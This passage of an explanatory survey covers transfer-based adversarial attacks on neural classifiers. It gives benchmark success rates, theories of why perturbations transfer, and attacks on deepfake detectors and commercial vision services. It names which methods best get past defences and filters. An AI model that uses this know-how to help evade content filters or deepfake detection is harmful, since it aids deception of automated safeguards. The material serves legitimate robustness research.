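An early version averaged the networks' probabilities instead, and other versions average their logits. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network has little effect on the others, so the search favours weaknesses that the networks share.

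The benchmark's basic ensemble combined ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. It fooled ViT 32.2% of the time and Swin 65.3%, compared with 14.5% and 28.1% for momentum on ResNet-50 alone. The best ensemble attack, MBA, reached 53.7% on ViT. It fine-tunes a surrogate once to find a range of plausible parameter values, then samples several networks from that range. OPS did considerably better than MBA with a single ResNet-50, so transforming images can apparently add more useful variety than three extra convolutional networks.

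The table gives success rates for representative attacks. The last column is a network that went through adversarial training.

| Attack | Remedy | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | None | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 40.0% |
| Plain iteration | None | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
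| VMI-FGSM | Nearby images | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 53.5% | 41.9% |
| MEF | Flat peaks | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% |
| DIM | Resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.3% | 41.4% |
| OPS | Many transformations | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |
| BFA | Feature-level loss | 98.4% | 94.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% | 44.6% |
| DRA | Retrained surrogate | 94.3% | 96.8% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 70.8% |
| Basic ensemble | Four surrogates | 99.4% | 100% (also a surrogate) | 32.2% | 65.3% | 43.4% |

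Newer attacks aren't always better. Of the 21 gradient-based methods that the benchmark lists after variance tuning (2021), ten have a lower average success rate than variance tuning. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which papers test a new method against weak baselines or methods of a different type. Some of the weaker methods might still be useful when combined with others, but the benchmark did not test combinations.

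### Targeted attacks transfer much less

Targeted transfer is harder because the target network has to give the one label that the attacker chose. The benchmark allowed 300 steps for these attacks instead of ten, but many methods that succeeded on nearly every image against the surrogate still rarely succeeded against other networks. SU, an attack designed for targeted transfer, succeeded on 100% of images against ResNet-50, 6.2% against VGG-16 and 0.9% against ViT. OPS fell to 19.7% against VGG-16 and 13.0% against ViT.

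L2T performed best, reaching 80.5% on VGG-16, 84.3% on Swin and 41.5% on ViT. It was originally built for untargeted attacks and learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step. The benchmark paper's discussion calls Everywhere Attack the best method of this type, but in the paper's own table that attack scores below L2T on every undefended target, with 64.2% on VGG-16 and 23.0% on ViT.

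HGD, a defence that removes perturbations with a denoiser, did little against the best targeted attacks. L2T, for example, succeeded against it on 86.8% of images. The other four defences kept the success rate of nearly every targeted attack below 4%. On the adversarially trained network, OPS succeeded on 45.2% of images, more than twice its rate on the undefended VGG-16, while every other attack scored between 0.0% and 0.3%. No other attack in the benchmark shows a pattern like this, so the OPS figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

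### Counting images that the target already gets wrong

In the untargeted tests, the adversarially trained network mislabelled about 40% of samples from the weakest attacks. The rate was nearly the same for the one-step (40.0%), plain iterative (39.7%) and momentum (40.6%) attacks, although they affected other networks very differently. This is probably because the network mislabels nearly 40% of the images before any attack. The benchmark counts these errors as successful attacks. The targeted results fit this explanation, since an ordinary error almost never produces the label the attacker chose.

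The correction is simple if images the network already mislabels stay mislabelled under attack. If the network mislabels 39% of the original images, plain iteration's raw success rate of 39.7% falls to (39.7 − 39)/61, or about 1%, of the images that the network originally classified correctly. The corrected rate is 36% for OPS and 52% for DRA. The defence therefore stops plain iteration almost completely, but the strongest attacks still often succeed. The correction is small for ViT, because it mislabelled just 7.5% of the samples from plain iteration, including its prior errors.

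Another flaw in the benchmark's averages is that they include ResNet-50, the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds. Plain iteration has an average success rate of 27.7% over all 13 networks but 21.7% without the surrogate.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided prior errors by using only images that every network in the comparison had classified correctly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same budget of 16/255, OPS fooled ViT-B on 65.0% of images and Swin-B on 67.2%, well below the benchmark's 90.6% and 96.3%. Prior errors can't explain such a large gap, so it probably comes mostly from differences in the trained networks or the images. Networks with the same architecture can differ considerably in how easy they are to fool. Wang and colleagues point out that the newer ResNet weights in a popular software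 library, trained with stronger data augmentation, are more robust than the older ones.

Some papers also measure success on samples stored as exact decimal numbers, although a real attacker has to save an image file. Rounding to whole brightness levels or compressing the file can erase part of the perturbation. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the samples in a standard format before testing them.

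### Does a budget of 16/255 just spoil the image?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that high success rates at 16/255 can be misleading. A perturbation that large may remove so much of what networks need that many of them fail, even if they share no particular weakness. They repeated the attacks with a budget of 4/255 and with chosen labels. The table gives average success rates on ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

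| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

The smaller budget removed most of the transfer. Any attack gets weaker when its budget shrinks, though, so this alone doesn't show that the larger perturbations merely spoil the image. A better comparison is a perturbation of the same size that carries little information about the targets. Random noise did considerable damage to VGG-19 in the experiments by Naseer and colleagues, but the newer networks seem less fragile. PGD had the same budget of 16 levels as OPS and averaged 6.2%, so a large budget by itself has little effect on them.

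Targeted success is stronger evidence of transfer than untargeted success, because merely degrading an image would produce one particular label out of a thousand only by luck. L2T's targeted success rates of 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT therefore show that some perturbations at 16/255 can push a second network toward the chosen label. The near-zero targeted rates in the table are less informative, because Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran these attacks for ten steps instead of 300, and BFA produced the chosen label on only 27.0% of images even on its own surrogate.

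Whether the distortion matters depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants to get a picture past an automatic filter may not mind visible noise, as long as people can still recognise the picture. The rates at 16/255 are the relevant ones for that attacker, but we can learn little from them about perturbations that nobody would notice.

### Three fields where transfer is weaker

Several 2026 studies outside ordinary image classification found much less transfer, usually with simpler attacks. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, attacked six models that compare two satellite images of the same place and label what has changed, for example from cropland to buildings. They measured how much each attack reduced a model's F-score, an accuracy measure that reflects both missed changes and false alarms. PGD reduced it by 88.1%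 on average on the model used to make the samples and by 4.4% on the others.

Most of the exceptions involved models that share components. CPGNet and BGSNet use the same encoder, the component that turns an image into features. Samples made on CPGNet reduced BGSNet's score by 26.6%, and samples made on BGSNet reduced CPGNet's by 12.8%. Samples transferred between two models from another architecture family reduced scores by 10% to 12%. Samples transferred between the two convolutional models, which have different encoders, reduced scores by only about 1%.

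An attacker without access to the model might still succeed despite these low figures. The tests used a perturbation budget of 2/255, an eighth of the benchmark's, and a PGD attack with none of the remedies for overfitting. Yu and colleagues warn against treating weak average transfer as evidence of security.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested the effect of shared parts more systematically. Deepfake detectors label a picture of a face as real or manipulated. The researchers trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (general training before the specific task) and five sets of deepfakes. They used each one as the surrogate for attacks on all the others. In these attacks, they altered 2,000 deepfakes by up to 8/255 to make them pass as real, and counted only the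 images that the target had originally labelled as manipulated.

One attack was a version of AutoAttack. The other, CW-EOT, lowered the average of a Carlini and Wagner loss over ten random rotations, shifts and rescalings at each step:

minimise the average over T of max( m(T(x + δ)) + κ, 0 )

Here δ is the perturbation, m is positive when the detector labels the image a deepfake, and κ is a safety margin. Both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images on the surrogate. On other detectors, AutoAttack's success rate averaged 7.2% and CW-EOT's averaged 19.5%. The random transformations probably help, but this comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because CW-EOT also keeps changing the image until it clears the safety margin.

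The next table shows how many percentage points each shared feature added to the success rate when the other features stayed the same.

| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Deepfakes used for training | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Architecture family only | +3.7 | +7.1 |

Which similarity matters most depends on the attack, so no single measure of how alike two networks are will predict transfer for every method.

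Low averages can also hide a serious weakness. For each image, Mamede and colleagues checked whether any sample from any surrogate fooled the target. The success rate was 96.4% with all 59 other detectors as surrogates, and 64.5% without those that had the target's architecture or its complete set of training deepfakes. These rates are upper limits, since an attacker with one attempt wouldn't know which sample to send, but an attacker who can retry could approach them. The detectors were fairly weak on deepfakes unlike the type they were trained on, so the results may not apply to better detectors.

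Transfer also depends on the pair of models for neural operators, which are networks used in place of slow physics simulations. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) trained four designs to predict pressure and flow in a heat exchanger from 102 inputs. Their attack used an evolutionary search instead of gradients to find a single input to change, and it counted as successful if the prediction moved by more than 30%.

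Samples made on one design, S-DeepONet, succeeded 83% of the time on that model but only 2% to 6% of the time on the others. Samples from two other designs transferred 9% to 36% of the time. All four models had learned from the same simulations and were about equally accurate, so shared data did not guarantee transfer here. S-DeepONet reads the heat measurements in sequence, and its design largely explains why it is unusually sensitive to the last few.

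Roy and colleagues suggest combining different designs, because a sample that fools one probably won't fool the rest. That would stop an attacker who targets one model without knowing about the others. It may offer less protection against someone who optimises a sample on several models at once, as ensemble attacks on images do.

### Commercial image systems

Attackers of a commercial image service face obstacles that are absent from benchmarks. They may not know the network, its training data or its full list of labels, and the service may resize or compress the image before classifying it. The attack on Google Cloud Vision described earlier shows that surrogates can still be very effective.

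That attack used the service's answers to adjust the weight of each surrogate, so it wasn't pure transfer. But it sent only about three queries per image, far too few to estimate a gradient or trace a decision boundary. Almost all the information about how to change the image must therefore have come from the surrogates.

Attackers can prepare for unknown image processing by averaging over transformations. Mamede and colleagues describe an earlier study that used this method against deepfake detectors. The detectors were based on leading entries to a public competition, and each had its own way of finding and cropping faces. A single perturbation worked across video frames and transferred to detectors that the attacker had not used.

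Public pretrained networks could make commercial systems easier to attack, because developers often fine-tune them for their own tasks. In the deepfake study, shared pretraining added 21 percentage points to the success rate of CW-EOT, even though the detectors had learned their final task separately. A company that builds on a public network can therefore be exposed even if it keeps its own data and parameters secret.

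### Does hardening a network stop transfer?

Adversarial training protects well against samples made on ordinary networks when the perturbation budget is small. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one at a budget of 4/255. Samples made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of images with PGD and 2.2% with OPS, even though both networks had the same architecture.

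An attacker can instead use a surrogate hardened by adversarial training. When samples were transferred among four such networks with different architectures, PGD succeeded 5.8% of the time on average and OPS 5.9%, at the same budget. These rates are low, but the hardened networks were also difficult to attack directly. PGD succeeded on 42.0% of images when it had full access to the hardened ViT-B, and on about a third as many (13.6%) when the samples came from the hardened Swin-B.

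Hardened surrogates also work well against ordinary networks at larger perturbation budgets. PGD samples made on the hardened Swin-B at 16/255 fooled four ordinary networks on 78.5% of images on average, compared with 6.2% for samples made on an ordinary ResNet-50.

Purifiers, which are defences that clean the image first, did worse in one test. Wang, Zheng and colleagues made samples using a fast diffusion purifier as part of the surrogate and tried them on eight other purifiers, including blurring, JPEG compression and slower diffusion methods. At 4/255, the samples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. However, every purifier fed the same ResNet-50 classifier, which the attacker could see in full. The test shows that keeping the purifier secret gives little protection when the classifier is known, but it didn't cover the case where both are secret.

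Defenders can also train a network to resist transferred samples. In ensemble adversarial training, they train it on samples made on other, fixed networks, which is also how a transfer attacker would make them. However, the training covers only the surrogates and attacks that the defender included.

A similar approach failed when Papernot and colleagues retrained their Google-hosted classifier on transferred samples. But this was a hard test, because the attacker could query the retrained classifier to train a new surrogate.

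The 2026 benchmark tested its denoising defence, HGD, against attackers who sent no queries. HGD's denoiser was trained on adversarial samples made on several standard networks, and it worked well against older attacks. Plain iteration fooled HGD on 5.9% of images and the undefended Inception-v3 on 17.7%, while momentum fooled them on 17.9% and 37.4%. HGD's advantage shrank as the attacks improved. Variance tuning fooled HGD on 47.5% of images and Inception-v3 on 57.3%, and OPS fooled them on 98.1% and 98.7%.

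## Why do adversarial samples transfer, and when do they not?

A sample transfers when the change that fools the surrogate also pushes the input over one of the target's decision boundaries. This probably happens mainly because models trained for the same task learn the same patterns in the data, including patterns that a small change can reverse. The explanations proposed since 2014 are mostly compatible, but none reliably predicts whether a given sample will fool a given model.

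### Transfer between two linear models

The earlier worked example shows the basic mechanism. A linear classifier with 100 features gave an input a score of 0.5. Moving each feature by 0.06 in the direction that lowers the score reduced it by 0.6, which flipped the label.

Suppose a second linear classifier also gives the input a score of 0.5. Its weights are also of size 0.1, but their signs match the first model's on only 80 features. The same change lowers the second model's score by 0.006 for each of those 80 features and raises it by 0.006 for each of the other 20. The score falls by 0.36, to 0.14, so the label stays the same. To flip it, the change to each feature must exceed 0.5 / (60 × 0.1), or about 0.083, compared with 0.05 for the first model. If the signs match on 50 features, the effects cancel, and a larger change doesn't help. If they match on fewer than 50, the attack increases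 the second model's confidence in the original label.

The cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6, so the transferred change has 60% of the effect of one designed for the second model. The same reasoning applies to any pair of models with gradients, as long as the change is small. If the attacker moves the input a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

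ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos θ

where g_t is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis and colleagues built their explanation of transfer on these quantities. The length ‖g_t‖ measures the target's sensitivity, and cos θ measures gradient alignment. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* describes a related metric, which divides the effect of a transferred perturbation on the target by the effect of one made on the target itself.

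Demontis and colleagues' third factor is the complexity of the surrogate. A flexible model fits chance patterns in its training data, so part of its gradient is specific to that model. If each model's gradient consists of a shared part and a specific part of equal length, all at right angles to one another, the cosine between the two gradients is 0.5. Halving the surrogate's specific part raises the cosine to 0.63. A simpler surrogate can achieve this, which is why simple models did well as surrogates in their tests. Under the same assumptions, averaging the gradients of four surrogates also halves the specific part, which helps explain why ensemble attacks transfer well.

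A target's sensitivity can matter more than its alignment with the surrogate. In Raj and colleagues' tests, the random forest mislabelled most of the samples it received, although these rarely fooled the surrogate. A forest has no useful gradient, but the same principle applies, and a very sensitive target can fail even when the surrogate supplies little useful information.

### Do real networks behave like this?

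Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. That classifier learns similar weights from different subsets of the data, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights should also be aligned with another's. If this is right, models should often misclassify the same adversarial samples and give them the same wrong labels.

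To test the prediction, they made samples on a maxout network, a deep network built from linear pieces. They gave these samples to two shallow models: softmax regression, which is linear, and an RBF network, which responds strongly only near particular points. When softmax regression and the maxout network both misclassified a sample, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%.

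The gap supports the linear explanation, but the RBF figure is surprisingly high, since random guessing among the nine wrong digits would produce agreement only 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network must also behave partly like a linear model. Alternatively, some altered digits may actually look more like one wrong digit than the others, so that any reasonable classifier makes the same mistake.

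The evidence that aligned weights explain transfer is weaker for large networks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five ImageNet networks and found that their gradients were almost at right angles. Yet samples made on one network reduced the others' accuracy to between 5% and 39% on images that all five had originally classified correctly. The researchers concluded that aligned weights don't explain transfer on ImageNet.

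That conclusion may be too strong, because the perturbations were large, averaging about 23 brightness levels (root mean square). Carlini and Wagner needed only about one level to produce any wrong label on ImageNet. If the target is as sensitive as the surrogate, a perturbation 23 times larger than necessary can succeed even if the cosine between the two models' gradients is only 1/23, or about 0.04. Two random directions among 150,528 brightness values typically have a much smaller cosine, about 0.003. The estimate is rough, since a network's loss isn't linear over such distances, but it shows that nearly perpendicular gradients don't rule out transfer through weak alignment.

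### How close are the decision boundaries?

Liu and colleagues suggested instead that samples transfer because the networks' decision boundaries line up. They mapped the labels that five networks gave to altered versions of one photograph of an anemone fish. One axis of the map followed VGG-16's gradient, and the other followed a random direction at right angles to it. Each network recognised the fish only in a central region, and the edges of the five regions nearly coincided. The edges were also closer to the original photograph along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction.

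One photograph is weak evidence. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distances more systematically, on MNIST and Android malware. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the input. A sample that goes a little past the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's too. The main exceptions were samples made on a support vector machine, for which the gaps were much larger.

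Early adversarial training did little to prevent transfer. In the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was an average ℓ2 distance of 1.64 from the input. Adversarially training the target widened the gap between its boundary and the surrogate's from 0.32 to 0.63, but the attack could move an input by 5, more than twice the distance needed. Goodfellow and colleagues' results suggest that such training also made the trained network's gradient slightly misleading to an attacker. Their adversarially trained network mislabelled 17.9% of samples made using its own gradient and 19.6% of those made using an ordinary network's.

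*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that a sample transfers exactly when the original and altered inputs lie on different sides of one of the target model's boundaries. This is more or less true by definition, so aligned boundaries describe transfer but don't explain why different models have similar boundaries. Good alignment on average also doesn't determine whether a particular sample will transfer.

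### How many harmful directions do models share?

Even if two models' gradients differ, many directions other than the gradient can lead to a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues used a geometric result to count these directions. If the attacker needs only a fraction α of the loss increase that the gradient direction gives, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each provide it. For example, if a fifth of the increase is enough, there can be up to 25 such directions.

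On two fully connected MNIST networks, the average image had about 44 such directions that fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of them also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the target 89% of the time. The figure of 25 appears in the paper's abstract, but it doesn't hold for networks in general. On two convolutional networks, only 15 directions fooled the surrogate, and about two of them transferred. The count also rises with the budget. The ℓ2 budget of 5 is large for MNIST, because it allows an average change of about 46 brightness levels per pixel.

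*PubDef* (2023) collected 264 adversarial versions of a single test image and found that about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among the perturbations. This supports the idea of a small shared space, although some of the samples came from the same surrogate, which would make them more alike even without such a space.

The shape of the loss also affects transfer. In Liu and colleagues' map, VGG-16 had a small hole inside the region where it recognised the fish. The other networks had no such hole, so a sample that lands there fools only VGG-16. Attacks that search for flat peaks in the loss should avoid such holes, and they do transfer better than plain iterative attacks.

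But flatness on the surrogate doesn't guarantee that a sample will transfer to the target. The two linear classifiers have no holes or bumps, yet nothing transfers between them when their weights match in sign on only half the features. OPS also transfers better than the best flat-peak attack in the tests described earlier, so flatness is at most part of the explanation.

### Why would different models learn the same weaknesses?

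The strongest evidence that the weaknesses come from the data is an attack that uses no model. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the 3s and the 7s in MNIST separately, then shifted each image in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. The digits remained easy to read, though some showed a faint ghost of the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
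|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They also proved a condition under which this kind of shift transfers from the input to a more complex model's internal features. The quadratic model meets the condition on this task, so any accurate linear and quadratic models will share the weakness. The convolutional network doesn't meet the condition and was also the hardest to fool.

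The difference between an average 3 and an average 7 is visible to people, but other patterns aren't. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that classifiers learn any pattern that predicts the label, including fragile ones that a tiny change can reverse. Models trained on different samples of the same data tend to learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them fools all of these models. The main experiment works like this:

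1. Take an image of a dog, and perturb it slightly so that a trained classifier labels it a cat.
2. Put the altered image in a new training set with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
3. Do the same for the other images, then train a new classifier on nothing else.
4. Test the new classifier on ordinary images with their correct labels.

In one version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so every dog was labeled as a cat. A classifier that learned only the visible content would then label ordinary dogs as cats. But the new classifier did well on ordinary images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help predict the label.

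The paper also predicts that samples made on the original classifier will more often fool architectures that learn well from the mislabelled images, because these architectures probably pick up the same fragile patterns as the classifier. The results matched this prediction.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the training experiment with a similar result, but argues that fragile patterns can't account for every adversarial sample. Some samples, which the paper calls "adversarial bugs", exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights without using any pattern in the data. The hole in VGG-16's map may be an example. We expect adversarial bugs to transfer badly.

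Models trained on the same data don't necessarily share weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST by giving two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. This relationship predicts the label perfectly, and a quadratic model can use it but a linear model can't. Before the alteration, more than 60% of adversarial samples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, small changes still fooled each model easily, but perturbations made for one didn't work on the other.

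### Interference between features

A more recent explanation, proposed in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), is that attacks exploit interference between the concepts a network represents. A network often has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, meaning separate numbers in an internal layer. It then can't give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others, so activating one concept partly activates or suppresses others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

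For example, suppose a network represents four classes in two dimensions, with A in the opposite direction to C and B in the opposite direction to D. Its score for A is the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and its score for B is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D. An input with evidence of 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B gets the label A. Adding 0.3 of evidence for C lowers A's score to 0.7, so the label becomes B, although A still has the most evidence.

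A second network might instead place B opposite C, and A opposite D. The same change then lowers B's score to 0.5 and makes the correct label safer. Samples should therefore transfer only between networks with similar arrangements.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this in small artificial networks by changing which kinds of evidence tended to appear together in the training data. When the evidence for each class varied independently, networks with different random starting points learned different arrangements, and 5% of samples transferred. When classes were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. In networks with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial samples.

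The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on ten image classes and checked whether interference in the final layer predicted how an attack affected the scores of classes other than the original and the new label. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions before that layer, but 0.16 with ten, so final-layer interference explains little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions. However, strong regularisation, which discourages large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 even without a narrow layer. The arrangements were similar across training runs, as the explanation requires, but the transfer rates come only from the artificial networks. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as one sufficient cause of adversarial samples, but don't claim that it is necessary.

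### What do the explanations predict?

The explanations differ most clearly in their predictions about targeted attacks, different architectures and different training data. Some of the predictions below follow from an explanation but don't appear in the paper that proposed it.

| Explanation | Attacks with a chosen label | Different architectures | Different training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned weights | Should often transfer, since models agree on wrong labels | Should matter little if both models are nearly linear | Should matter little if the data have the same source |
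| Aligned boundaries | Transfer only if the regions for the chosen label overlap too | No prediction without measuring the boundaries | No prediction without measuring the boundaries |
| Shared directions | Harder, since fewer directions lead to one label | Fewer shared directions, less transfer | Fewer shared directions, less transfer |
| Fragile patterns | Transfer if both models learned the chosen class's patterns | Matter if they favour different patterns | Matter if different patterns predict the label |
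| Gradient alignment | Require alignment of the gradients for the chosen label | Matter only through alignment and sensitivity | Matter only through alignment and sensitivity |
| Flat regions | Require a wide region with the chosen label | Wide regions tolerate small differences | Wide regions tolerate small differences |
| Interference | Transfer if the arrangements match | Matter little if the data fix the arrangement | Matter if the correlations change |

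In Liu and colleagues' tests, samples made on one network produced the label the attacker chose on another network at most 4% of the time. This counts against a strong form of the aligned-weights explanation. Models sometimes agree on a wrong label, as when the study's three ResNets all first mistook the anemone fish for an orange, but an attacker who wants a particular label can't rely on such coincidences. The map through the fish photograph contained at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so moving along the gradient could not produce most of them.

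Using four surrogates raised the rate on a fifth network to between 11% and 46%, depending on the network. When Liu and colleagues mapped one of these attacks, the fifth network's region for the chosen label was in about the same place as the others' but much smaller, which fits the boundary explanation well.

Data-based explanations of transfer predict that a model's architecture should often matter little, and some results support this. Samples made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 about as often as samples made on two larger ResNets did. But in the deepfake study by Mamede and colleagues, samples clearly transferred better between models with the same exact architecture. Architecture probably affects which of the available patterns a network learns.

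Shared training data are neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. Naseer and colleagues' surrogate, trained on X-rays, shared neither data nor labels with its ImageNet target, but its samples still did much more damage than random noise. Roy and colleagues' four models learned from the same simulations, but samples often failed to transfer between them. If the interference explanation is right, correlations in the data should matter more than the particular examples, but nobody seems to have tested this on real images.

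### Do robust networks share more weaknesses?

In a July 2026 study, Wang, Zheng and colleagues concluded that defences trained for the same kind of robustness share weaknesses, even when their architectures differ. The table compares average PGD success rates on ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. The surrogate and targets are ordinary networks in the first row, and all are adversarially trained in the other rows.

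| Attack | Budget of 4/255 | Budget of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 to ordinary networks | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| Robust ResNet-50 to robust networks | 4.5% | 36.9% |
| Direct attack on the same robust networks | 29.5% | 83.5% |

At the smaller budget, the first two rows differ by less than two percentage points, so the claim of shared weaknesses depends on dividing the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack. The result is about 15% for the robust networks and, if direct attacks on the ordinary ones nearly always succeed, roughly 3% for those. At the larger budget, the difference is obvious without this division, although Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that large untargeted perturbations may simply spoil the image.

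Gradient alignment explains this pattern well. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive, so few attacks succeed, but it also seems to make different networks sensitive in the same places. Wang, Zheng and colleagues marked each pixel value by whether increasing it raised, lowered or barely changed the loss. The maps of two ordinary networks had almost nothing in common, and neither did the maps of an ordinary network and a robust one. The maps of robust networks resembled each other and concentrated on meaningful parts of the image.

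Adversarial training may make a network's adversarial samples transfer better by changing which patterns the network relies on. It teaches the network to ignore patterns that small changes can reverse, and the sturdier patterns that remain may be the same for most architectures. *Defense That Attacks* supports this explanation with maps of the image regions that influence each network's output. Ordinary networks relied on small, localised details, so perturbations made on them were specific to one model, while perturbations made on adversarially trained networks tended to affect more general features.

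If ordinary networks use both sturdy and fragile patterns, samples should transfer better from robust networks to ordinary ones than the other way round. Two ResNet-50 networks showed this difference when perturbations were limited to 4/255. PGD samples made on the robust network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6% of images, compared with 0.4% in the opposite direction.

These low rates also show that a shared architecture isn't enough for transfer. The study found the same in systems that answer questions about images. It compared CLIP, a widely used image encoder, with three robust encoders of the same architecture, keeping the rest of the system fixed. Samples made with CLIP fooled the robust versions at most 0.6% of the time. Samples made with one robust version fooled the others 6% to 12% of the time, compared with 13% to 14% for direct attacks.

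The study doesn't show that architecture is unimportant, however. In the same-architecture pairs where transfer was weak, one network was ordinary and the other robust, so their training differed. *Defense That Attacks* found strong transfer between closely related ordinary networks, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, which probably learn very similar features.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend that developers design defences with different weaknesses, so that breaking one doesn't expose the rest. Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits show that this is possible in principle, since their two models were both vulnerable but shared no weakness. But an attacker who knew about both models could still fool them with a single image by adding the two perturbations together.

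## How is a generative adversarial network used to attack a classifier?

An attacker can use a generative adversarial network (GAN) against a classifier by including that classifier, or a surrogate for it, in the GAN's training. The generator learns to change inputs so that the classifier mislabels them. Once trained, it can alter a new input in a single pass. Many attacks based on this idea drop the discriminator and train the generator only against a fixed classifier. The two generators with the highest average success rates in the 2026 benchmark were trained this way.

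### The game between generator and discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs as a way to produce new data that resemble a training set. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a sample G(z), such as an image. The discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample is real rather than generated. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

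Training adjusts both networks according to the same quantity V, which the discriminator should make as large as possible and the generator as small as possible:

min over G, max over D of V = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

The first average runs over real samples x, and the second over random inputs z. If the discriminator gives real samples a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If it can't tell them apart and gives everything 0.5, V is 2 log 0.5, or about −1.39. Training alternates between the two networks:

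1. Take a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones, and adjust the discriminator to raise V.
2. Generate a new batch, and adjust the generator to lower V.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of x under the real and generated distributions. An image that is three times as likely among real samples as among generated ones gets 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, against this discriminator, V reaches its minimum only when the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly. The discriminator then returns 0.5 for every sample.

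The proof that training reaches this point assumes that training can adjust the generated distribution directly. In practice, training adjusts the parameters of neural networks, so the proof doesn't apply, as *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes current methods as practical ways to improve training, not exact solutions to the game.

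Two training problems also affect attacks built on GANs. Early in training, the discriminator gives generated samples such a low probability of being real that the generator gets almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) rather than lower log(1 − D(G(z))). When D(G(z)) is 0.01, this makes the gradient with respect to the discriminator's logit 99 times larger. The generator can also collapse, producing nearly the same sample from many different random inputs, if it trains for too long without updates to the discriminator.

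### Why an ordinary GAN is not an attack

The "adversarial" in the name refers to the contest between the two networks. In the cat-and-airplane example mentioned earlier, Dasgupta and Collins confuse this contest with an attack on a classifier. An ordinary GAN has no cat picture to alter, because its generator starts from random numbers. Their survey also lists adversarial training and defensive distillation as defences for the discriminator, although people normally use them to protect a classifier.

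To attack a classifier, a generator must produce images that the classifier gets wrong much more often than usual. A generator that perfectly matched the distribution of real photographs would not do this, because the classifier would misclassify the same share of its images as of real ones. The generator's loss therefore has to include a third network, either the target classifier or a surrogate.

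### AdvGAN, step by step

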